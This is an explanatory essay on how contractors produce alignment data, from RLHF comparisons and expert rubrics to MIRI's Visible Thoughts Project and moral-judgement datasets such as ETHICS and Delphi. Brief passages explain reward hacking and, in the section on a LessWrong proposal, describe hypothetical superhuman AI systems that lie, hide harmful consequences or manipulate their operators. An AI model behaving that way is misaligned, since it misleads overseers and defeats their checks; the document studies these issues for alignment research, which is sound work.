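# Paying contractors to produce alignment data: costs, rater quality, and what human judgements can and cannot encode

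## What contractors are paid to produce and how models learn from it

Alignment data consists of examples and judgements that people make so that a developer can train an AI model to behave as people want. Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to predict what comes next in a vast body of writing, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it may follow a question with an answer, a list of further questions or an invented fact, because its training text contains all of these. Developers address this in a later stage called post-training, using data that comes partly from contractors. They pay these workers by the task or the hour, usually through an intermediary company, to write answers or judge them.

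The jobs listed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models include choosing between answers, evaluating safety, and adversarial testing (trying to provoke a model into misbehaving). Roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

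Anyone who pays for alignment data wants to know how much data a given sum buys and how good it is. It is harder to know what the judgements can represent. When a rater (a contractor who judges a model's outputs) picks the better of two answers, it is debatable whether her choice records a value, a passing taste or a guess at what the employer wants. A model trained on enough of these choices will reproduce whichever it was.

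### From instructions to finished data

The developer first decides what behaviour it wants and writes instructions for the contractors, often long ones full of corner cases and priorities. Their wording can affect how the finished model behaves. For InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022 and an ancestor of today's chatbots, the instructions told contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning answers that admit uncertainty. The model hedged at length over simple questions, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, suspected that this instruction was partly responsible. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model wrote a paragraph on why nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

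A vendor such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor then finds the contractors. Applicants may first have to pass a video interview with an AI avatar, as Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes. Those who are accepted receive work as "tasks", self-contained units of writing, correcting or grading. They may not know whom they are working for when they apply. Job postings typically leave out the developer's name, and contractors must sign non-disclosure agreements, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. The developer needs someone to design the screens that contractors work in, set the pay, catch bad data early and foresee how people will misread the instructions. *Data collection for AI alignment*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats this as a rare skill, closer to running a business than to research.

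According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a typical contract for judgements of model outputs runs for about six weeks, with a delivery every week. The developer uses the early batches to calibrate the instructions and expects to discard more of them than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. The timing is tight because raters should judge outputs from the model in training or a closely related one. Models differ in their phrasing and mistakes, so judgements of last year's model are less useful for training this year's, and a developer cannot simply collect them all in advance.

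Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies. He found that it mostly described the form of the annotation task well but included very little on how the companies choose and train annotators. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Much of what is publicly known in detail therefore comes from a few research papers from 2017 to 2022, when the teams were small and the researchers answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

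### What a contractor can hand over

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "A friend has asked me to read her first novel. I found it dull, and she plans to send it to literary agents next week. What should I tell her?"

A contractor could write the reply herself. She might advise the user to speak up before the manuscript goes out, be honest about the slow opening, and mention a character who felt real. Her reply would be a demonstration, which is a complete answer or course of action that a person writes for the model to imitate.

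She could instead read two replies from the model. Reply A recommends telling the friend that the book is wonderful, because she wants encouragement. Reply B recommends telling her the truth, kindly, this week. The contractor picks B, and her choice is a comparison. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, which Lambert counts among the main reasons the method works so well. But a comparison only records which reply is better, so one would have won even if both had been poor. Many interfaces let the rater say how strongly she prefers B, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers have often discarded this detail and trained only on which reply won.

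A rating is a score for a single reply, say five out of seven for B. Ratings seem more informative than comparisons because they could in principle rank answers to quite different questions, but they depend on every rater meaning the same thing by "five". Developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information.

To make a rubric, the contractor writes down what a good reply would have to do. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt. Each criterion usually has a weight, and a reply's total is the weighted sum of its scores. For the novel, the contractor might give three points for steering the user away from false praise, two for urging a conversation before the manuscript goes out, and one for suggesting something specific to compliment. Reply B meets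 the first two criteria but not the third, so it gets five out of six. Reply A gets zero. The result is again a single number, but unlike with a click, anyone can see which criteria earned the points.

To produce an ethical label, a contractor reads a short description of an act, such as someone telling a friend that her dull novel is wonderful, and marks the act as wrong, acceptable or dependent on circumstances. Raters for the InstructGPT work produced similar labels, marking whether an output gave harmful advice, denigrated a protected class or expressed a moral judgement. The researchers used these labels to measure their models. They had also tried a broader label, "potentially harmful", but dropped it because raters had to speculate about how somebody would later use the text.

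A few experiments also record the contractor's bodily signals. An eye tracker could measure how long she looks at Reply A's advice to lie, a chest strap could record her pulse, and an electroencephalography (EEG) cap could record her brain's electrical activity from the scalp as she reads. These signals don't directly show her judgement, so an experimenter has to link them to the words on the screen or to the choice she made.

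### How training uses it

Developers use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. They give the model a user's question followed by the contractor's reply, and adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make each successive word of the reply more probable. This is the same operation as the original training on web text, applied to a much smaller and more carefully selected set of text. After some thousands of examples, the model tends to answer new questions in a similar way.

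Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation training rewards closeness to the human text regardless of which differences matter, so it does not distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice of synonym. It also trains the model to copy careless demonstrations along with good ones.

Models learn from comparisons less directly. The developer first trains a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and a reply and returns a number. It is usually a copy of the language model with the last layer, which produces words, replaced by one that produces a score. For each pair of replies, training pushes the score of the one the rater chose above the score of the one she rejected. Developers assume that the gap between the two scores determines the odds that a rater would prefer one reply to the other, as in the Bradley-Terry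 model, a statistical model of pairwise choice. Because only the gap matters, the zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

The reward model can then score replies that no person has read, which makes reinforcement learning possible. The language model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. This repeats over many thousands of prompts with no rater involved. The whole process, from collecting human comparisons to training the reward model and then the language model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

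Developers use a reward model to save money. Reinforcement learning requires a great many attempts, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes paying a person to score every one as "prohibitively expensive". A reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements can score any number of attempts. But its scores are estimates, reliable only for text similar to its training data, and a language model trained to raise its score will drift towards replies that score well without being good, which engineers call reward hacking. The standard precaution is a penalty that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the supervised version it started from, which keeps them similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

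### From video clips to expert rubrics

Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, worked with simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of video clips, each lasting a second or two, and said which was better. They could also call a tie or decline to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds, and a whole experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, with people judging less than one per cent of what the learning system did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that seems hard to score with a hand-written formula. Earlier researchers had also trained systems on human preferences, but this work reduced the human time required enough to make the method practical for modern neural networks.

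Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in 2020, using 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from the smaller of two RLHF models to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43 per cent. Length slightly complicates the result because the RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries, but most of the larger RLHF model's advantage remained after the researchers corrected for it.

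InstructGPT combined demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning to train a model for general use. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, after testing how well they recognised harmful outputs and responded to sensitive subjects. Most of the prompts came from customers who were already using earlier versions of the model. OpenAI trained a first, supervised version on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, so each ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

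The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a separate group of contractors who had produced none of the training data, and they favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The preference was therefore not limited to the people whose data trained the model, but both groups came from the same vendors, so people unlike them might have chosen differently. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model follows the stated preferences of a particular set of people, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, doing a paid job under OpenAI's instructions. These contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. To save money, most comparisons were given to only one contractor, so most of the data doesn't show whether a second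 would have disagreed.

By then, developers had begun to hire more skilled contractors. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to look up answers online, used 56 contractors, most with degrees, because judging a researched answer takes more skill than judging a summary. By 2026, vendors were recruiting air traffic controllers, litigators and improv actors. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) profiles Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now tests models with cases from her own practice. She is one of tens of thousands of experts working through Mercor. They consult others in their field to write a rubric, then grade the model's answers against it, and the developer trains the model to earn good grades.

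Rubrics also let a developer make a small amount of expert time cover many prompts. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta had experts hired through Surge write 1,645 difficult prompts, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria, to test how well models follow complicated instructions. Expert rubrics for every prompt in a full training run would be too expensive, so the team trained one model on a small set of expert-written examples to write more rubrics, and another on human gradings to check whether a reply met each criterion. This checking is a form of AI feedback, in which a model's judgements replace a human rater's. Training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the resulting scores raised its result on the team's own test by 6.7 percentage points and also improved its results on public tests.

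Instruction-following is easier to judge than many qualities, since most people would agree on whether a reply kept to a word limit. Humour is harder because people laugh at different things, as Mercor found when it hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to write jokes and rubrics meant to make a model funnier. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that the answer was to find experts who know how humour varies from place to place. That would require several rubrics for "funny" and someone to decide which one applies to each user.

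## Written demonstrations, reasoning traces and imagined scenarios

### Prompt, draft, training example

When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, it had few suitable prompts for people to answer, because customers of the original GPT-3 rarely sent it plain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked their contractors to write some. The contractors made up arbitrary tasks, as varied as possible, and wrote instructions with several worked examples, such as a rule for sorting tweets followed by a few sorted tweets. They also wrote prompts based on the uses that people on OpenAI's waiting list had described.

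A contractor then wrote the answer. OpenAI told her to work out what the user probably wanted, to skip the prompt if she couldn't tell, and to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. It trained the model on these answers, but for the final evaluations it told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

The finished set had 12,725 training examples, about nine tenths of them on prompts that contractors had written. It contains less writing than one might expect from its size. The researchers could turn one instruction and its worked examples into several training examples by showing the model different selections of the worked examples. Most answers were also short, with a median of 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) on contractors' prompts and 39 on customers', or a sentence or two.

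Ouyang and colleagues also trained two GPT-3 models on much larger sets, each with about a million examples from a public collection of language tasks. Both did slightly worse on the kinds of prompt that customers sent than the model trained on the contractors' small set of demonstrations. The public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification. But classification and question-answering made up about 18 per cent of what customers wanted, against 57 per cent for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

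The model was trained on the full set of demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting the text of demonstrations it had not seen. That is normally a sign to stop training, but raters preferred the later versions.

For *WebGPT*, a demonstration was a sequence of browser actions. The untrained model could not use the team's text-only browser because it did not know the commands. Contractors therefore answered questions, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", using the same small set of actions that the model would have: search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage, go back, finish and write. The model then learned to imitate each command, given what was on the screen at that moment.

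The team tried to give the person and the model the same view, with a few exceptions. The model had no memory of earlier steps, so the researchers added a summary of past actions to its input. People like to scroll one notch at a time, so the software merged repeated scrolls into a single command. The team collected 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each.

### Ideal answers with checklists attached

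The job has since grown from writing a sentence or two to several hours' work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. She joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each question, then a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. The project ended within days of her joining.

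A model can learn to code by trial and error because a program can test whether its code runs, but no program can reliably test whether an advertisement or a financial analysis is any good. Developers therefore want the checklist as well as the answer, and AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what "good" means in their line of work.

Some of the questions are close to commissioned research. One asked biology PhDs to summarize the laboratory methods available before August 2024 for testing the effects of many non-coding DNA variants on gene expression. They had to give each method's strengths and drawbacks and recommend one for a budget under $50,000. According to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering such questions, which took about two hours each.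 Mercor's *Rubrics Evaluator (Professional experience)*, a standing advertisement for management consultants, asks for a case from a job the consultant has done and a reference answer for grading a model's attempt. Mercor's *Business Domain Expert*, an advertisement for a one-off study, allows three to ten hours per task and forbids AI assistants at every stage, since the buyer could otherwise be paying for a chatbot's answers.

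Developers publish little about how they review and revise this work. Teams that build benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, hire similar experts and describe the process in more detail. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), an expert first submits only a prompt, which a reviewer can approve, reject or send back for changes. The expert writes the rubric after the prompt is approved, to avoid drafting criteria for rejected prompts, and a reviewer then checks the rubric too. A language model comments on drafts, but the expert remains responsible for them. *GDPval* (2025) has 1,320 tasks, each pairing a request with a finished piece of work. Every task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, with revisions in between.

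A rubric's author needs criteria to grade answers, but she often works out what those criteria should be by grading some. Researchers call this problem criteria drift. Suppose the contractor in the earlier example gives a point for suggesting something specific to compliment in the friend's dull novel. She may then see a reply that compliments the font and realise that her criterion was too loose. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, tried to limit the drift by having its team agree on general criteria before anyone wrote criteria for particular tasks. It also had experts write fewer first drafts. They supplied hand-made examples, which language models used to generate tasks, criteria and reference answers. Experts then revised these, and a different expert approved them.

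*Rubricon* (2026) has a model do even more of the drafting, with an expert's answer or step-by-step method as optional input. The prompt includes a warning that the expert's method may be one of several good methods, and that the others should pass too. Without this warning, a rubric built from a single answer could reward responses for imitating that answer.

Reviewers also decide which questions to keep. For *Xpertbench* (2026), experts submitted more than 1,000 prompts, and a panel kept only those with clearly definable success criteria, excluding any that depended on subjective preference. That is sensible for a test, but a developer who filtered training data this way would discard many of the questions on which people's values differ and would need another kind of data to learn about them.

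### The Visible Thoughts Project

An ideal answer doesn't show how its writer arrived at it. In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, offered up to $1.2 million for writing that included the writer's reasoning. MIRI (2021) wanted to test whether a language model would become easier to understand if it learned to write out its thoughts on the way to its output.

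The setting was a text role-playing game where a "dungeon master" describes a world and a player types his character's actions. MIRI chose it because language models were already fairly good at English prose, and because an introspective author can often explain why she would write the next paragraph a certain way. For each step of the game, the author wrote the dungeon master's thoughts, the passage the player would see, the player's action and its outcome, in that order. She could add shorter thoughts in between, for example to work out what an ambiguous action meant.

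In MIRI's sample, zombies attack a magical academy and the player hears a shout. The dungeon master's thoughts first establish that the shout comes from Morven, a fire mage, and that the player's roommate can recognise the voice but knows nothing about the zombies. The roommate then says he hopes nobody is about to set the academy on fire. MIRI asked for this kind of reasoning from inside the story, which it called Watsonian, and for reasoning about the story, which it called Doylist after the author of Sherlock Holmes. A Doylist thought might be that the player is stuck and needs a clue.

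Each step would contain about 300 words, including about 250 words of thoughts, and a full "run" would have about 1,000 steps. MIRI estimated that a skilled author would take two months to write one run and that it needed around 100 runs, or 30 million words. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and a further $1 million for a batch of 100. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, or people he appointed would decide which runs were good enough. MIRI also hoped the money would attract someone who could organise the writers without much supervision.

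Some readers of the announcement thought the runs were far too long. Models of the day could take in about 2,048 tokens at once, less than one per cent of a run. These readers also thought it would be easier to find 1,000 people who could write 60 pages each than 100 who could write 600. MIRI's side replied that long stories are easier to write per step, since an author can pick a premise and carry on, but that it would gladly pay for shorter ones in proportion to their length.

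Others doubted that the thoughts would explain the story, because a model could learn to produce plausible versions of both by unrelated routes. MIRI planned to test this by editing the thoughts and checking whether the story changed to match. That is a reasonable test, but it required first building the dataset and training a model on it.

The first partial run to meet the standard had 266 steps and arrived in January 2022. In March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes for new runs and instead paid $10 a step, which was half the original rate and about three cents a word. New writers first received $100 for six to eight steps and an outline, then $50 for five more steps after feedback, and then a contract. MIRI stopped recruiting that October and closed the project in May 2024.

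MIRI's *May 2024 newsletter* (2024) thanks the project's many writers but gives no count of finished runs. It explains that nobody had emerged to build the organisation MIRI wanted, and that the field had changed, so data that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful in 2024. A few months later, OpenAI released o1, the first of the models that write out their reasoning before answering. Developers trained these models largely by reinforcement learning and did not need a library of human authors' thoughts.

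### Writing for a machine nobody has met

*Idea: build alignment dataset for very capable models*, a LessWrong post responding to InstructGPT, proposed a different use for writers' imaginations. It argued that training like InstructGPT's works only if the reward model can judge what the AI proposes to do. The available data, it said, all concerned either basic morality or AI systems of limited ability, so it would not help a reward model judge the plans of a system more capable than any person.

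Each entry in the proposed dataset would give a scenario or request, followed by several possible AI actions ranked from best to worst. Most of these actions would require superhuman ability. In the good examples, the AI would ask people what they wanted, explain its plans and their consequences, check often whether to continue, and warn of ways its training might have failed. It would be honest even when that annoyed people or made the job harder. In the bad examples, the AI would lie, make accurate but misleading statements, leave out important consequences, or manipulate its operators. The bad examples would also include an AI that kills everyone and fills the universe with easily made copies of happy humans.

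Writers could add the thoughts that led to each behaviour, as in MIRI's project. The post said that the work might be boring and that most people able to do it were already busy with alignment research. It therefore suggested a forum game in which players would propose and rank a superhuman AI's actions, and a "quest master" would narrate what happened next.

Someone who had made such datasets at OpenAI replied with encouragement and advised building a tiny version oneself first, then switching early to paid contractors. They expected the instructions to need several rewrites, because the contractors' first attempts wouldn't be right. They also recommended collecting data that would be used now, "not for some nebulous possible future research". Another reader also wanted to start very small, so that almost every step would produce something of value. A third said that charities had money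 for alignment research and that hiring contractors would be better than relying on volunteers.

MIRI's experience supports most of this. It first asked for whole stories of 1,000 steps, but later had new writers start with a paid sample of six to eight steps and gave them feedback before they went on to a longer run. The experiment that would have used the data was also some way off, and by 2024 there was much less reason to do it.

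A further reply argued that even when people role-play a superintelligent AI, the situations and responses they invent come from a very different distribution than the one that matters. Developers would still be hoping that the model generalises correctly, just as they would with ordinary data. Someone else concluded that if generalisation has to be solved anyway, fairly mundane examples of ethical behaviour would probably do.

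A writer cannot describe a plan she cannot think of, so the superhuman part of each entry would be a placeholder, such as "the AI designs a new antibiotic". This alone may not matter much, because the proposal ranks conduct, and people have long experience of judging the conduct of those who know more than they do. For example, a patient who could not perform an operation can still say that the surgeon should have mentioned the risks.

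The greater difficulty is that the entry tells the rater about the deception. Suppose it reads, "The AI does not mention that the antibiotic will also kill a soil bacterium that crops depend on." Any rater would rank that near the bottom, and a reward model could easily learn to do the same, because the sentence states the omission. A real system might hand over several hundred pages of chemistry in which the omission is invisible. A reward model trained on the dataset would have learned to recognise descriptions of deception, but might be no better at detecting deception itself. Including the misleading report in the entry would help, but the writer would need to know enough chemistry to fake one.

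Some experimental evidence supports the worry. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2023 to March 2024* grants report describes a study of whether training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. Models that had learned to follow instructions on the easy tasks did not naturally do so on the hard ones, even where the researchers were fairly confident that the model knew enough to answer. The reward models had not learned to judge whether a reply followed the instruction, and favoured personas that resembled text from the internet. Current models may do better. But the gap between an easy question and a hard one is presumably much smaller than the gap between a contractor's story and a real superhuman plan.

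Other evidence is more favourable to the proposal. About 96 per cent of InstructGPT's data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet the model could write a French story about a time-travelling frog and answer questions about a computer program. Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure how often this worked, and the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. Still, contractors had taught it something about following instructions that applied well beyond their own examples. Meta's rubric training in 2025 also improved results on both public tests and the team's own. In both cases, though, people could already do and check the new tasks.

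The imagined scenarios may therefore be more valuable for testing than for training, a use the post also mentions. A developer could train a reward model on ordinary cases and see how it ranked the superhuman ones. A high ranking for a plan that openly involved manipulating the operators would be a clear warning. Correct rankings would be weaker evidence, since the entries make the right answer easy to spot.

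### What imitation can carry

*WebGPT* shows imitation working well. The model already had most of the abilities it needed, such as reading comprehension and composing an answer from several passages, but it lacked a procedure. It learned from a few thousand recorded sessions which commands existed and roughly when a sensible person would use each. Format and tone transfer in a similar way, because they appear in every example and the model can already produce many of them. Training GPT-3 on InstructGPT's demonstrations, which were a sentence or two long, was enough to make it outperform GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt.

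A model trained only to imitate written demonstrations is roughly limited by the skill of the people who wrote them. *WebGPT* argues that raters would not normally prefer such a model's answers to its demonstrators' more than 50 per cent of the time, though it might do slightly better by smoothing out their occasional slips. It would still not learn a search strategy that none of them knew. Raters preferred the answers of *WebGPT*'s best system to the demonstrators' 56 per cent of the time, but that system did more than imitate. It wrote 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. Raters preferred the chosen answer to the purely imitative model's 68 per cent of the time.

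This is one reason developers moved from general contractors to physicians and consultants, and why they now buy rubrics along with answers. An expert can sometimes write criteria for work better than her own, just as a critic can judge a novel she could not have written. Reinforcement learning against those criteria can reward an answer that no demonstrator produced, although it still depends on the expert's ability to recognise good work.

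Cases that no writer thought of are harder to handle. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there were many theories, including that eating socks helps the brain leave its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model had not learned to object to false premises because few of its training prompts contained them. It had learned to be helpful and to hedge, so it answered the question with tentative theories.

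They expected that contractors could greatly reduce the problem by hunting for prompts that made the model fail, which would then go into the training data. Contractors are well placed to find the sock failure, since anyone can see that people don't eat socks. The antibiotic failure is harder to find because contractors would first have to notice that something was missing.

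## Ethical judgements written and labelled for pay

Most demonstrations and comparisons teach a model about right and wrong only when a task happens to raise a moral question. Researchers have also collected moral opinion directly, by paying some people to describe acts and others to judge them. Whoever commissions such a dataset has to decide who writes the scenarios, what to ask about them, how many people will label each one, and what to do when the labels conflict. Items with conflicting labels have usually been discarded.

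### The ETHICS dataset

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 short examples for testing whether a language model can predict widely shared moral judgements. Most of it was written in spring 2020 by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small payments. The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain who had to pass a qualification test to write scenarios.

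Four of the five parts are based on traditions in moral philosophy: justice, virtue ethics (character), deontology (duties and rules) and utilitarianism (well-being). The fifth, commonsense morality, covers everyday intuitions about whether someone acted wrongly.

| Part | What people wrote | What the model predicts | Examples | Rule for keeping an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Reasons for treating someone differently; claims about what someone deserves | Whether each is reasonable | 26,547 | 4 of 5 labellers agree |
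| Virtue ethics | Scenes that show a character trait | Whether a given trait fits | 38,000 | 3 of 3 agree |
| Deontology | Excuses for refusing a request; duties that come with a role | Whether each is reasonable | 25,296 | 4 of 5 agree |
| Utilitarianism | Situations ranked by pleasantness | Which of two is more pleasant | 22,818 | A majority of 7 agrees with the ranking |
| Commonsense morality | First-person accounts of an act | Whether the act was clearly wrong | 21,759 | 4 of 5 agree, or 95% of Reddit votes |

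Workers often wrote near-identical examples with opposite labels. In one pair, Eric sees a man running towards the lift and either holds the door with his foot or presses the "close" button. Both versions contain a lift, so a model cannot use that detail to tell them apart and has to rely on what Eric did to the man.

For the utilitarian part, workers ranked situations as a typical American would. The model learns to give each situation s a number U(s). For a pair in which people found s₁ more pleasant than s₂, training minimises −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This loss shrinks as U(s₁) rises above U(s₂). Reward models are trained on comparisons in the same way. The scores were not always sensible. One model gave winning $100,000 a score of 15.2 but winning $101,000 only 14.9.

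A separate group of workers then relabelled every item, and the researchers discarded those that failed the rules in the table. They had already avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. About half of the commonsense examples are longer stories from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement, and removed highly political or sexual ones.

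Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately chose clear cases for ETHICS. The dataset labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do so, because readers are meant to assume that the text mentions anything important. Hendrycks and colleagues also thought the dataset was large enough to measure a model's grasp of ethics but too small to teach a model ethics. *JETHICS* (2025) applies much the same design in Japanese, with about 78,000 examples, and also excludes examples on which labellers disagreed.

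### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

Other researchers soon used part of ETHICS to train Delphi, a model that takes a short description of an act and returns a moral judgement, such as "it's rude". The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, put Delphi on a public website in October 2021. The fullest account is *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

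Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds 1.7 million judgements from four existing datasets. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb about everyday life. Another 144,000 come from Moral Stories, which pairs moral and immoral actions in short narratives, and 28,000 come from Social Bias Frames, which contains social media posts that workers marked for offensive implications. The commonsense part of ETHICS supplied 21,000. The original preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), also described 28,000 pairs of actions for which Delphi had to pick the more acceptable one.

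The number of separate human judgements behind the Norm Bank is well below 1.7 million, because the team made multiple examples from the same judgement. It took a rule such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", had software reverse it to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained Delphi to agree with the first and disagree with the second. It also attached contexts to actions, turned statements into questions, and varied the punctuation and capital letters.

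On examples held back from training, Delphi's answers matched crowdworkers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, scored 79.5 per cent. The comparison favours Delphi, which had trained on other examples from the same sources and could pick up their conventions. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when the researchers put worked examples in its prompt, so familiarity with the kind of answer required probably explains much of the gap. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on a thousandth of the data.

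Delphi's answers could also change with context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, doing so to save a child as okay, and doing so to please a child as wrong.

Visitors to the website soon found worse answers. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors could also fairly easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal judgements from it. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and then terms that visitors had to accept before asking anything.

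Jiang and colleagues later measured some of these problems. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3 per cent of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When they reworded the statements to say that people *should have* each right, the failure rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the original failures may therefore have reflected how the world is rather than how it ought to be. Delphi also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

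The team tried two fixes. For the first, it took 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into the website, mostly about gender, race and other identities, and paid at least three people to check Delphi's answer to each. Retraining Delphi with the corrections cut its failure rate on the human rights test from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent.

The second repair added explicit rules. Given "mass genocide for greater good", the new system breaks the phrase into parts, collects Delphi's judgements of each part and of paraphrases of the whole, and applies ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Some of these judgements will conflict, so the system bases its verdict on the most consistent set it can find. This improved accuracy by 3.7 per cent on morally charged questions designed to mislead Delphi, but reduced it by 2 per cent on ordinary ones.

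### What the critics said, and the reply

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a model trained to make ethical judgements would be unsafe however accurate it became. Several of their objections concern the data. The labellers whose demographics were recorded were overwhelmingly white and American. Many of the judgements were not obviously moral ones. Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee both while pregnant and if you're Mormon. The descriptions also lacked context, which can matter because people sometimes resolve a dilemma differently in virtual reality than on paper.

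Talat and colleagues' deeper objection would apply even to a perfect sample. They see ethics as a continuing public argument in which people revise what they used to accept, so an average of today's opinions records one moment in that argument and cannot replace it. Delphi's builders described the system as a model of what people think, but Talat and colleagues replied that a system which tells a user "it's wrong" is telling her what to do.

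Jiang and colleagues answered by appealing to the American political philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one might discover the principles behind people's moral judgements by collecting many of them on many cases. The researchers argued that learning from examples leaves less room for their own values than writing the rules would. They conceded that the crowd might share a prejudice. Rawls had seen this problem too, and later wanted principles of justice and common opinion to correct each other, which the system with explicit rules tries to do. The researchers also cited evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that moral systems have a good deal in common. They said that Delphi was not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

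The claim to be merely descriptive is more convincing for the Norm Bank than for the website. A survey would show, for example, that 62 out of 100 Americans thought an act was wrong. Delphi gave only a verdict, so a visitor who disagreed couldn't tell whether she was disagreeing with almost everyone or with a bare majority.

### Datasets that keep the disagreement

Recording how verdicts split is not technically difficult. *Scruples* (Lourie et al., 2020) used the same Reddit forum as ETHICS but stored the full spread of verdicts for each story. It contains 626,714 judgements on 32,766 stories. Half the stories have eight judgements or fewer, which is enough to show that people disagree but too few to measure the split precisely.

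*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer items and many more raters. 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot, giving 15,000 ratings of how harmful it would be for an AI to answer helpfully and accurately. This is a narrower question than whether an act is wrong, but it's close to what a developer must decide when training a chatbot to refuse requests.

To find borderline cases, the team took 5,692 requests from an existing safety test and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to plainly harmful. For example, a harmless version might ask how a pin tumbler lock works, a middle one how to open a basic lock with household objects, and a harmful one how to pick a house lock quickly without leaving a trace. A search algorithm then picked 150 of the resulting 62,612 requests, with a target of 64 per cent from the middle three levels and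 2 per cent from the two extremes. A set filtered for consensus would have roughly the opposite distribution.

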